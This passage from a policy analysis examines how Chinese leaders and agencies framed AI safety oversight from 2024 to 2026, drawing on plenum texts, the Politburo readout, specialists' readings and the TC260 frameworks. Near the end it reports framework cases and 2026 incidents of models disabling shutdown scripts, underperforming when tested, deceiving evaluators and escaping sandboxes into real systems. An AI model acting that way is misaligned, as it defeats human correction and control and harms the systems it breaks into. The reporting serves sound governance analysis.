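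Sheehan and Ng may have been describing parts of the same publication. If so, there are fewer independent explanations than it seems. Xi's name on the materials gives them authority but is not evidence that he wrote the section on AI.

Zhuang Rongwen, head of the Cyberspace Administration, discussed what the decision meant for his field in an interview with Xinhua on 12 August. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he planned for China to develop its own large models and computing power, and to guide the use of AI in different industries. China would also maintain safety/security "bottom lines" through standards for testing and emergency response, and prevent misuse such as leaks of personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations.

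Emergency response fits the disaster reading, but the examples of misuse are problems an internet regulator routinely handles. Of these, fake information is the hardest to reconcile with Sheehan's argument. He told Colville in September that the idea of AI safety in recent policy documents did not include deepfakes (realistic synthetic recordings or images). That may be true of the decision itself, but Zhuang, whose agency would do much of the work, did not separate content from safety as clearly.

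### The study-guide line on growth and safety

The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) interpreted the plenum more boldly. The magazine considered the decision Xi's clearest signal yet that he took seriously the concerns of "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. It cited a study guide for Party officials, which Xi had reportedly edited himself. According to the guide, China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety".

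It is unclear whether this line is about AI. If it comes from the section on AI oversight, it is an unusually direct statement that the leadership would accept somewhat slower AI development for the sake of safety. In a section on the economy or workplace accidents, it would be conventional, since Xi has long asked officials to balance development and security, and the decision itself contains a promise that "high-quality development and greater security reinforce each other".

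Some evidence supports the first reading. The Economist presented the line as a clue to Xi's thinking on AI, and the cautious tone that Ng found in the study materials would fit that reading. But the quoted words do not mention AI, and "growth" is an odd word for progress in a technology. Only the Chinese sentence and the heading above it could settle the question. Until someone produces them, the line should be treated as weak evidence of what Xi believes.

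Another phrase attributed to the guide, "the fate of all mankind", is less dramatic than it sounds. The Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative had already linked AI governance to humanity's fate, so the guide may simply repeat a fixed formulation.

The Economist also cited a letter that Xi sent in June 2024 to Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University computer scientist and one of China's most prominent voices on AI risk. The magazine said the letter praised Yao's work on AI, while Sheehan told Colville that it congratulated Yao on 20 years of working in China. Yao had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, so Xi could well have written to him without sharing his fears about AI. The letter does show that Yao remained in official favour despite his warnings.

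### Higher priority or standard language?

Bit Wise quotes Sheehan's first reaction to the clause, which he called "the clearest indication we've seen" that concern about AI safety had reached the top of the Party. He also thought the leaders intended to act. By late August he was more guarded. He still saw a real rise in AI safety's priority, but wrote that neither the risks nor the planned regulation was clear.

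Sceptics reply that this reads too much into half a sentence. Drafters of Party documents include some lines for completeness and others so that officials can later show they had considered a problem, and a list of hazards is a natural place for such lines. On this view, "AI safety" was a fashionable addition, and officials' real priority was still that AI companies' chatbots give politically acceptable answers.

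The record of earlier plenums partly supports the sceptics. China Brief cites an assessment that most of the prominent reforms announced at the Third Plenum of 2013 "stalled or were eventually reversed". It also notes that the 2013 decision had no section on national security. The 2024 decision did, and the leaders may have included AI in it as part of a general habit of treating more subjects as security questions.

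Both views predict more official documents that mention "AI safety", so such documents would not show which view is right. More detail from top leaders would be better evidence, because a phrase that exists for show can stay the same for years. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* judged the plenum's wording vaguer than the Politburo's wording in April 2025, which suggests that the leaders kept working on the issue after the plenum.

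The dangers that lower officials chose to write about also provide evidence, though so far it is mixed. In September 2024 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and a loss of human control, but Concordia AI found that its technical measures mostly did not address these dangers. The China Media Project, which connected the framework with the plenum clause, noted that it also dealt with "ideological security", as a sceptic would expect.

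Sheehan thinks new institutions would be stronger evidence, especially a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In August 2024 he reported rumours that the government was seriously considering one. CnAISDA, a Chinese association presented abroad as such a counterpart, followed in February 2025. Shanghai's city government also set up an AI safety laboratory, but it does not count as a result of the plenum because it was set up on 8 July 2024, a week before the Central Committee met.

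The hardest test would be whether officials held back a commercially valuable Chinese model because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Sceptics would have difficulty explaining such a decision. Sheehan's reading would seem too generous if officials only ever intervened over political content or personal data.

Sheehan's cautious August version of the argument seems about right, given the evidence from 2024. The sceptics can explain the clause, but they have more trouble explaining the section on AI safety in study materials edited under Xi's name and the *People's Daily* article on large models. Zhuang's interview suggests that frontier AI risk was still only part, and perhaps a small part, of what officials took the clause to mean.

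### "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"

The reasoning behind this slogan, which Sheehan calls long-standing, is that a country without advanced technology depends on others and cannot protect itself. By this reasoning, lagging behind the United States is also a danger, so anyone who proposes a rule that would slow Chinese developers has to show that the danger from AI is greater.

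Xi expressed the same worry at the plenum in different words. In his explanation of the decision, which Bit Wise excerpts, he complained that China still relied too much on key technologies controlled by others. The longest of the decision's 60 tasks, according to China Brief, is the one on reforming science and technology. AI oversight gets only half a sentence.

The slogan is a stronger argument against some safety measures than others. Pre-release tests, accident reports and research on controlling models take developers fairly little time, and their supporters can argue that a serious accident would set the industry back. A pause in training or a cap on computing power is much harder to defend. Sheehan therefore expected safety work to grow alongside the effort to catch up, without replacing it.

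*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth, depending on how China judges its technological position and its economy. If so, the plenum's oversight clause would matter more when the leaders think China is catching up and the economy is healthy. The Central Committee's later proposal for the 2026–2030 plan put growth first. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, the proposal calls on China to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications" before it asks for stronger governance and better laws and ethical guidelines.

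### What the clause offered experts

In July 2024 the Central Committee ordered an oversight system for AI safety, so Chinese scholars who wanted a regulator no longer had to argue that China needed one and could write about how to build it. Zhang and Li did so in January 2025 in Beijing Normal University's journal, in a section devoted to studying and implementing the plenum's decision. Their title repeats the decision's clause on AI safety oversight word for word. They argue that oversight is the inevitable response to AI's risks, and that it would also remove institutional constraints and release new sources of economic growth. The second argument counters the objection that regulation holds back development.

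The clause's vagueness was also useful, because experts could propose different systems and present each as what the Party had asked for. One possibility was a national AI law. Ng describes two drafts by Chinese scholars with provisions on frontier safety, special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI. But a senior official of the national legislature had indicated that he preferred to apply existing rules flexibly and test policies locally first.

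Another possibility was to extend the Cyberspace Administration's existing registration process. Developers of generative AI services have to register them and submit a safety self-assessment, which so far deals mostly with social stability and data. Ng points out that regulators could add a question about biological weapons to the same form. The change to the form would be small and would not need a new law or agency.

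The clause offered much less for international cooperation. The leaders do not mention working with other countries against the risks of AI anywhere in the decision. They include AI among the subjects for Belt and Road cooperation, but as something to develop together. In other tasks they promise more scientific exchange and encourage international scientific organisations to set up in China. They also mention China's part in global security governance, right after promising to counter foreign sanctions. An expert could cite these passages to support joint research or a new international body in China, but none of them concerns AI risk.

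The omission is probably not a sign of disapproval. A Third Plenum deals mainly with domestic reform, and China Brief considered it unusual that this one covered foreign affairs at all. The study materials were also more encouraging than the decision. They included a text edited under Xi's name that approved of European legislation, the safety summits and American standards, so a Chinese scholar could recommend learning from these examples. Recommending that China accept limits agreed with other governments would be a much larger step. For that, an expert still had to rely on the 2023 Initiative, with its objections to exclusive groups and coercive measures.

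Together, the two texts best supported modest technical proposals. A scholar could argue that comparing test methods with foreign laboratories would help China build the oversight system the Central Committee had ordered, and would also be the kind of cooperation Xi had offered in 2023. Sheehan thought such narrow technical engagement might be possible even while binding agreements remained unlikely. He cited the Cold War, when the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations because it wanted even the Soviet Union to have it. He acknowledged that no comparable technology yet existed for AI.

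## The Politburo study session on AI, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second collective study session on AI, six and a half years after the first. According to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), AI is the only science and technology subject to have had two sessions. The official topic was strengthening the "development and supervision (*jianguan*)" of AI. The Central Committee had also used the word *jianguan* in its call for AI safety oversight nine months earlier. Xinhua's headline on the readout omits supervision and mentions only self-reliance, applications and "healthy and orderly" development.

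DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, gave the leaders an obvious reason to return to AI when it released impressive models in December and January, despite more than two years of American chip controls. ChinaTalk estimated that if the organisers had begun preparing in January, the session would have been ready a few months later, in late April.

### What the readout covers

CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, from the Washington think tank's translation project, prints the readout in Chinese and English. It has eight paragraphs. In the first, Xi says that China should use its "new national system", a phrase for the state mobilising resources across the country, to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable" direction. The second paragraph reports that Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture and made suggestions, but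 not what he suggested. The other six summarise Xi's speech in about 835 Chinese characters, which divide roughly as follows:

| Paragraphs | Subject | Share of the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Overview: AI's importance, China's progress and its gaps | 25% |
| 4 to 6 | Research, chips and software; industry, computing power and data; policy support and talent | 48% |
| 7 | Risks, laws and emergency response | 13% |
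| 8 | International cooperation | 14% |

In the overview, Xi praised China's progress but admitted weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. CSET's translation of the Xinhua readout omits the sentence about these weaknesses, so it doesn't specify the "disparities" that China must face. Xi also promised to improve AI oversight mechanisms, in a sentence mostly about innovation and industry.

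In the fourth paragraph, which is about catching up, Xi called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, and for a hardware and software system that would not depend on foreign suppliers. The newsletter Sinocism took this as more bad news for the American chip maker Nvidia. In the fifth paragraph, Xi listed China's advantages in data, industry and market size, and asked companies to lead in turning research into products. The sixth covers taxes, government procurement, finance and intellectual property, along with AI education at every stage of schooling and better career support for researchers.

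Much of this had already appeared in the readout of the 2018 session. ChinaTalk compared the two readouts and found that the emphasis on applications had grown, moving from phrases about "needs" and "problems" in the body of the 2018 text to the headline in 2025. The change suggests more interest in spreading existing technology through the economy than in inventing new technology.

### The risk paragraph

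Risk has its own paragraph and takes up about an eighth of the speech, a large share compared with earlier leadership texts.

Xi began by describing both "unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented" risks and challenges, but the Chinese phrases differ slightly. The opportunities are *qiansuo weiyou*, which nobody has had before, while the risks are *qiansuo weiyu*, which nobody has encountered before. Xinhua translated the second phrase as "unprecedented" in a news report, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), and as "not seen before" in a fuller version, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). The fuller version is closer, because "unprecedented risks" suggests very large ones in English, while the Chinese phrase means only that they are new. Even so, Concordia AI found no earlier case of the Chinese government using the phrase about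 AI.

Xi then told officials to speed up work on laws and regulations, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines. He also told them to build systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The first instruction is broad enough for officials to meet it without a national AI law. Xi did not ask the standing committee of the national legislature to do more than it had already promised. For 2025, it had promised only more "legislative research" on AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

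The second instruction is the most specific thing a top-level text had contained on AI risk up to then, as a comparison with the earlier texts shows:

| | October 2018 | July 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the risks | "Potential" | None | "Unprecedented" |
| Instructions | Analyse and prevent risks; study legal and ethical questions; draw up laws | Establish an oversight system | Speed up laws and rules; build systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response |
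| Subject just before *anquan* | National security | Cybersecurity | Emergency response |

Given the last row, "safe" is a better translation of *anquan* in 2025 than it was in 2018, although the slogan itself had not changed. In 2018 Xi used the slogan right after mentioning national security, which made "secure" a natural translation. In 2025 he used it right after discussing emergency response, and the readout does not mention national security. He addressed dependence on foreign technology separately, in the paragraph on chips.

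At the 2024 plenum, the leaders promised to "establish" AI oversight, but in 2025 Xi promised to "improve" it, as if it already existed. ChinaTalk thought the plenum's promise had yet to produce anything substantial, so the new verb is poor evidence of progress. Xi may have been referring to the rules on algorithms and generative AI that China already had.

ChinaTalk saw a resemblance between the three systems and papers that CnAISDA, the new Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, had handed out at the Paris summit in February. One of CnAISDA's aims was to set "early warning thresholds" for AI that might threaten humanity. ChinaTalk concluded that the thinking of safety-minded scholars such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan had reached the top of the Party.

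A more ordinary source, Chinese disaster management, is at least as likely. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are standard vocabulary in that field. The Central Committee had promised "monitoring, early warning" for biosafety in 2024, in the same task as the AI clause. Concordia AI reported that the head of the Cyberspace Administration spoke that August of emergency response standards for AI. In February 2025, the state's revised emergency plan included AI among the risks to monitor. Three days after that plan came out, the Politburo held a study session on public security at which, according to Concordia AI, Xi again grouped AI with disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs. Officials who already thought of AI as a public hazard did not need a scientist to suggest early warning. The two explanations may overlap, since Xue had lectured the Politburo on emergency management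 in 2019.

Xi did not specify what the monitoring systems should detect. They could track leaks of personal data, a surge of fake videos or a model's growing ability to help design a virus. Each would need different tools and staff, and officials could follow his instruction by building only the first two.

### Zheng Nanning and the missing large models

Zheng is known for his work in computer vision and pattern recognition, and has also worked on robotics and industrial automation. He was president of his university from 2003 to 2014 and a delegate to three Party congresses. Concordia AI noted that he had rarely discussed large models in public, and took his selection as a sign that the leaders were interested in much more than large models. In 2023 he gave a talk on "Machine Behavior and Embodied Intelligence", which fits a policy that puts robots and factories first.

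ChinaTalk was more hopeful, noting that both scientists who have briefed the Politburo on AI had spoken publicly about its risks. The newsletter compared them to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two Western pioneers of the field who now warn about it. The comparison suits Gao Wen, given his 2021 paper, better than it suits Zheng. Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword, said that technology had caused disasters before, and wanted philosophers and lawyers to help with the risks, but a cautious engineer might say the same about almost any powerful technology. Between 2016 and 2021 he also listed giving machines "self-awareness" among the field's great challenges, as a goal for researchers, whereas Gao and his co-authors had treated machine consciousness as a source of danger.

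If the organisers choose lecturers to deliver what Xi expects, the choice of Zheng suggests that Xi expected a broad lecture with a practical bent. It is weak evidence of what Xi thinks about frontier AI risk. Organisers who wanted the Politburo to hear mainly about that risk could have invited Yao, whom Xi had congratulated by letter the year before.

The readout does not mention large models, generative AI or general AI. The omission is surprising because the Politburo had mentioned general AI in April 2023, and the government's annual work report had mentioned large models in March 2025. Xi was not avoiding the subject either, since on 29 April he visited a Shanghai incubator for large-model companies and spoke of "explosive growth" in AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi inspects AI industry in Shanghai, calling for its development* (2025).

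The leaders may have chosen silence because a text meant to guide officials for years will stay current longer if it does not name this year's products, or because they did not want to favour chatbots over factory robots. The risk paragraph applies to AI in general, so Chinese scholars can cite it in support of work on either frontier AI risk or driverless cars.

### How specialists read it

The week after the session, DigiChina published short comments from several specialists, who disagreed about what mattered in the text.

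Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered the session Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He expected regulation soon and thought the session lent credibility to CnAISDA. His claim about Xi holds for 2025, but he was writing more than a year before the Shanghai speech that Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. His forecast of imminent regulation had less support, because Xi set no deadline and assigned the task to no agency. The readout also does not mention CnAISDA.

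Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how few signs she found that the Politburo's thinking about AI had changed since 2018, even though the technology had been transformed. She saw the choice of Zheng as further evidence. She added that the Chinese government was clearly aware of recent developments, given its work on generative AI rules. Toner is right about the technologies in the text, but her point is weaker for the risk paragraph, where the leaders had moved from a general wish to prevent risks to three systems they wanted built.

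Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a position between these two views. They thought the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's approach to AI safety. They pointed out that the slogan was old, that lower-ranking documents already contained similar mechanisms, and that the standards bodies had their own work plans, which a speech might not speed up. They considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the leaders had discussed frontier AI risk.

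Two other contributors hardly discussed risk. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society linked the passage on chips to the leaders' fear of falling behind and their sense that the United States was racing towards AGI to gain a decisive advantage. For Xi and the Politburo, he wrote, it was "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China believed it could win the competition by adopting AI widely, without joining a race to AGI. The headline and nearly half of the speech support Loke's view, but Xi also spoke of seizing the initiative and winning an advantage, which seems closer to Triolo's.

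The difference between Triolo's and Loke's readings matters for safety. A country that expects to gain mainly from using AI in hospitals and factories loses fairly little if a developer spends two months testing a new model, but that delay may seem intolerable if the country believes that the first to build a superhuman system will dominate the others. Chinese experts would therefore have an easier time arguing for tests before release if Loke's reading is right.

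In the Chinese text, Xi's phrase about a "paradigm shift" refers to the way scientists do research, which he wants AI to change. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute took it as a hint that policymakers would tacitly support AGI if it was useful and had basic safeguards. That reading goes further than the text allows, because the phrase has no clear connection with how capable AI systems should become.

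Wagner and Zhou's reading fits the whole text best. The risk paragraph contains new detail, but the other seven-eighths of the speech show that the leaders' main aim was still to build an industry. The session's audience inside China probably understood it that way too. In May, the propaganda office of a Beijing university assigned the readout to all staff and students as required reading, under its headline about self-reliance and applications (Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025)). The first optional reading was an article by Gao Wen explaining Xi's remarks on AI, with a title about seizing a "historic opportunity".

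### Did Xi borrow "global public good" from the scientists?

In the last paragraph, Xi said that AI can be a public good that benefits humanity. Singer described the phrase as "directly borrowed" from international statements such as one scientists signed in Venice in September 2024. If he was right, a proposal from Chinese and Western scientists had reached Xi's speech within eight months, which would be evidence of their influence.

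In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), which Singer co-authored, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Markets supply too little of such goods because whoever pays for them gets only a small part of the benefit. The paper applies this reasoning to AI safety, where a developer pays the whole cost of its precautions but everyone benefits when they prevent an accident.

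The scientists in Venice were taking part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states to recognise AI safety as a global public good because the risks are global. A Chinese report released at a Shanghai conference two months earlier had used the same phrase for AI safety, as part of a broader account of governance. ChinaTalk names Xue Lan, who also attended the Venice meeting, as the report's lead author, but Blomquist and colleagues list other names first when they cite it.

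Xi applied the phrase "international public good" to AI itself, as ChinaTalk pointed out. The rest of his paragraph is about helping the Global South build its technological abilities and closing the "intelligence divide" between countries. ChinaTalk suspected that he was partly trying to help Chinese AI spread abroad. It also took the use of "international" in the Chinese, where Xinhua's English has "global", as a hint that China would offer its friends better terms. The wording is weak evidence for that, because "international" may just be the customary adjective. A 2026 report from Fudan University also uses "international public goods" for China's AI cooperation with developing countries.

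Chinese diplomats had set a closer precedent. On 3 September 2024, days before the Venice statement, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson promised that China would continue to provide "global public goods", such as support for AI development in poorer countries (CGTN, *China pledges support for AI development and global cooperation*, 2024). Later that month, Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke at the UN on the same theme (Wang, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, 2024). The only new step in April 2025 was to apply the term to AI itself rather than to China's help with AI development.

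Scientists had also used the phrase outside Venice. In September 2024 another group of researchers, including some from the Chinese company Alibaba, signed the Manhattan Declaration in New York. They wanted to foster AI as a "global public good", according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"*. This is much closer to Xi's usage. People close to the Venice meeting also blurred the distinction between AI safety and AI itself. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, the magazine of the institute that helped host the meeting, calls AI safety the good and then, within a few lines, calls AI the good.

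Xi's drafters could have borrowed from the Venice statement. They could well have seen it, since Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) had publicised it and experts at a state laboratory had quoted the meeting's warnings in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body. But the drafters' wording is much closer to the Foreign Ministry's language on development than to the scientists' language on risk, so "directly borrowed" is too strong. At most, they took the scientists' noun and used it for a different purpose.

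Treating AI itself as a public good implies that a responsible country should share its models as widely as it can, while treating AI safety as the public good implies that it should fund precautions and sometimes keep a dangerous model to itself. A scholar who proposed limits on releasing powerful open models could not cite Xi's sentence for support, and opponents might cite it against the proposal.

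The same paragraph has less about cooperation against risk than the 2023 Initiative. The Chinese text of the Initiative, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks countries in one sentence to prevent risks together and to form a governance framework and standards with broad consensus. In 2025 Xi repeated the part about the framework almost word for word, but replaced the preceding part about preventing risks together with alignment of "development strategies". His paragraph on risk does not mention other countries. A readout is a summary, and the Initiative still stood, so the omission did not prohibit such cooperation. But an expert who proposed that China and the United States share early warnings about dangerous AI would have had to combine two subjects that Xi addressed in separate paragraphs.

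Whatever Xi meant by his sentence, some scholars have since linked the phrase to safety, as the scientists had. In November 2025 Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, two academics at a Chinese school of Marxism, wrote in a university journal that China was expanding the supply of "AI safety public goods". They presented this as part of China's own programme.

### Chen Yixin in *Qiushi* and Ding Xuexiang at Davos

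Ten days before the session, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published a long essay on national security in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. His ministry handles foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and political security. In a paragraph on technology, summarised by Concordia AI, he singled out only AI. Chen described its development as "explosive" and said that advanced countries were maliciously trying to stop latecomers from catching up. He also thought AI could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and the way societies govern themselves, so he wanted stronger risk assessment to keep such technologies "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

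Officials had used the slogan since 2018 for everything from chip supplies to content, and Chen, as a minister responsible for political security, had every reason to mean control by the Chinese state. The slogan is therefore too weak a basis for Concordia AI's suggestion that he was worried about losing control of AI. The essay is better evidence that the security services now regarded AI as part of their field. This could help experts who want the state to take AI risk seriously. It could also make foreign contacts harder, because academics take some risk when they discuss subjects that belong to the Ministry of State Security with foreigners.

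Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and Politburo Standing Committee member who heads the Party's commission on science and technology, had been more encouraging about cooperation. On 21 January 2025, he answered a question about AI after his speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the official account, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), he compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver will not dare to accelerate unless the brakes work. The comparison implies that safety controls allow a country to develop AI faster, which answers the old argument that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

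He then said that if competition between countries became disorderly, it would turn into a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a large, likely and ignored danger. He said China would not take part in "excessive" international competition ("unrestrained" in Geopolitechs' translation). Concordia AI found that nobody at his level had applied the term "gray rhino" to AI competition before, and that officials' earlier warnings of gray rhinos in finance had tended to accompany concrete action.

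Ding's remark was convenient for China. A country that is behind in chips gains if the country ahead slows down, and complaints about disorderly competition fit with complaints about American export controls. Ding was also speaking to foreigners, and three months later Xi told the Politburo to gain an advantage in AI. Yet Ding described the race itself as a danger, which Xi had not done in either the 2023 Initiative or the 2025 readout. For a Chinese scholar who wanted to argue that Beijing and Washington should restrain their rivalry over AI, this was the most useful thing any top leader had said. But Ding proposed a central role for the UN, whose record on nuclear safety and biosecurity he praised, so the scholar would have had to argue for direct talks with Washington without his support.

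## What officials did after the calls for oversight

The plenum's oversight system for AI safety is due by 2029, while Xi set no date for the systems he asked for in April 2025. By September 2026 Chinese authorities had issued a series of texts that bear on one call or the other. These are the main ones:

| Date | Text | Issuer | Legal force | AI risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Guidance | Many, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
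| February 2025 | Revised national emergency plan | Central Committee and State Council | Directs officials | AI in general, as a risk to monitor |
| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre | Guidance | Adds open models and job losses; more on weapons and loss of control |
| 22 September 2025 | Guide to AI emergency response | TC260 | Guidance | Harmful content, data breaches, cyberattacks |
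| 28 October 2025 | AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | National legislature | Law, without new duties for developers | None in particular |
| 27 November 2025 | Arms control white paper | State Council Information Office | Policy statement | Dual-use chemicals, military AI |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Cyberspace Administration, economic planner, industry ministry | Joint guidelines | "Operational loss of control", data poisoning |
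| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Guidance | Adds deception of evaluators, escape from tests, self-improvement |

### Three editions of the safety framework

TC260 very likely began drafting its framework before the plenum, although it published the first edition less than eight weeks after the plenum ended. The English text, SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), presents the framework as a way to implement Xi's 2023 Initiative, and an official at the Cyberspace Administration had suggested basing standards on the Initiative as early as November 2023.

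The framework included loss of control as a risk from the start. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the framework's drafters could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. But Concordia AI had found that the framework's technical measures mostly did not address such dangers.

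The second edition, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* dates to 15 September 2025, partly filled that gap. In its version of the scenario, AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then starts to gather resources and copy itself. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that, under the framework, developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, leave final decisions to humans, and install circuit breakers or "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, counted the passages on extreme risks among the most important updates.

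Sheehan and Singer also considered this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. The drafters warned that such models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. In response, they asked only for better assessment of how flaws spread from a base model to the systems that others build on it.

The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is the most specific about how models behave. Its preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models that optimise themselves and improve recursively, and calls for people to watch whether AI's speed and direction could exceed what humans can foresee and control. The chapter on risks adds that a model pursuing a goal may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse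 a user's instructions.

A box in the same chapter gives cases from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue a task after a user told them to shut down. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. In other cases, models exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems.

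TC260 names no company, but the last description fits a July 2026 intrusion that The Straits Times mentions, in which agents from the American developer OpenAI escaped and broke into the model platform Hugging Face. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past a British government institute's test sandbox, an environment that restricts what a system can reach. On 1 September, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance over models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems. That summer's incidents therefore seem to have prompted the additions on escape more than the 2024 decision or the 2025 readout did.

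Some of the framework's principles repeat the leaders' own phrases. One combines the Initiative's demand that AI always remain under human control with the monitoring, warning and emergency response that Xi called for in 2025. TC260 also repeated the Initiative's complaint about malicious disruption of the supply chain. The framework lists export controls by "certain countries" among AI's inherent safety risks, alongside flawed chips and vulnerable software components. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a column in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, called the export-control clause the most notable, and noted that the Chinese list also covers ideological security and "cognitive warfare", which American documents on AI risk leave out.

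None of the three editions is law. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training, but that the framework gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, agreed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the text is not mandatory. Wen still expects it to matter, because regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products.

 

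TC260 issues the framework with an official English translation, so Sheehan and Singer asked whether it was mainly meant for diplomacy. On balance they thought its main audience was Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, partly because the 2025 edition came out during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN a week later. The 2026 edition came out at the same annual event, but diplomats used it too. On 15 September, the day after its release and shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it when asked about American warnings of AI catastrophe, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

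Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the annual updates as the Cyberspace Administration's way of keeping its influence over AI policy through TC260.

### Emergency response

Officials began work on AI emergencies before Xi asked for it in April 2025, when they revised the national emergency plan that February. The plan mainly organises the government's own response to disasters and accidents.

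TC260's September 2025 guide applied the idea to companies. According to Concordia AI, the guide covers three kinds of incident: harmful or illegal content, breaches or poisoning of data, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. It sets four levels of severity, the highest of which includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Under the guide, companies that provide AI services should set up response teams, run drills, monitor a model's inputs and outputs, suspend or retrain the model if necessary, and report significant incidents to regulators.

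For its guide, TC260 chose hazards that Chinese regulators already handled. The guide briefly mentions AI-driven cyberattacks but does not mention loss of control. Concordia AI was still fairly hopeful about the guide because the response teams and reporting channels could later deal with more dangerous incidents.

Network operators do have a binding duty to report cybersecurity incidents. Mondaq's *Data Newsletter| Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties* describes measures, in force since 1 November 2025, that require operators of critical infrastructure to report an incident within one hour and most other network operators within four. The measures would presumably cover the theft of a model's weights by hackers, but probably not a model that deceived its evaluators without affecting anyone's network.

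### The Cybersecurity Law and the five-year plan

In October 2025 the legislature revised the 2017 Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added Article 20, on AI. Under this article, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety/security oversight. The law therefore now includes AI oversight, which the plenum had called for. But legislators put the article in the chapter on support and promotion, which sets out what the state will do, and Concordia AI found no new obligations for developers in the article.

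According to Mondaq, the draft revision on which the legislature consulted in September 2025 mostly concerned legal liability, and would have raised the maximum fine for companies that breach cybersecurity obligations to 10 million yuan. Higher fines give companies more reason to protect their systems, including AI systems, from attack, but do little about a model that is dangerous when it works as its developer intended.

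Like the plenum decision, the Central Committee's October 2025 proposal for the 2026–2030 plan asks for better laws and ethical guidelines on AI but leaves officials to choose the rules.

The arms control white paper of November 2025 was narrower but named a specific danger, the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that it believed this was the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that risk. The paper's sections on nuclear and biological weapons do not mention AI. Concordia AI suggested that the government may have highlighted the chemical risk to publicise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that it had co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

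### What companies have to do

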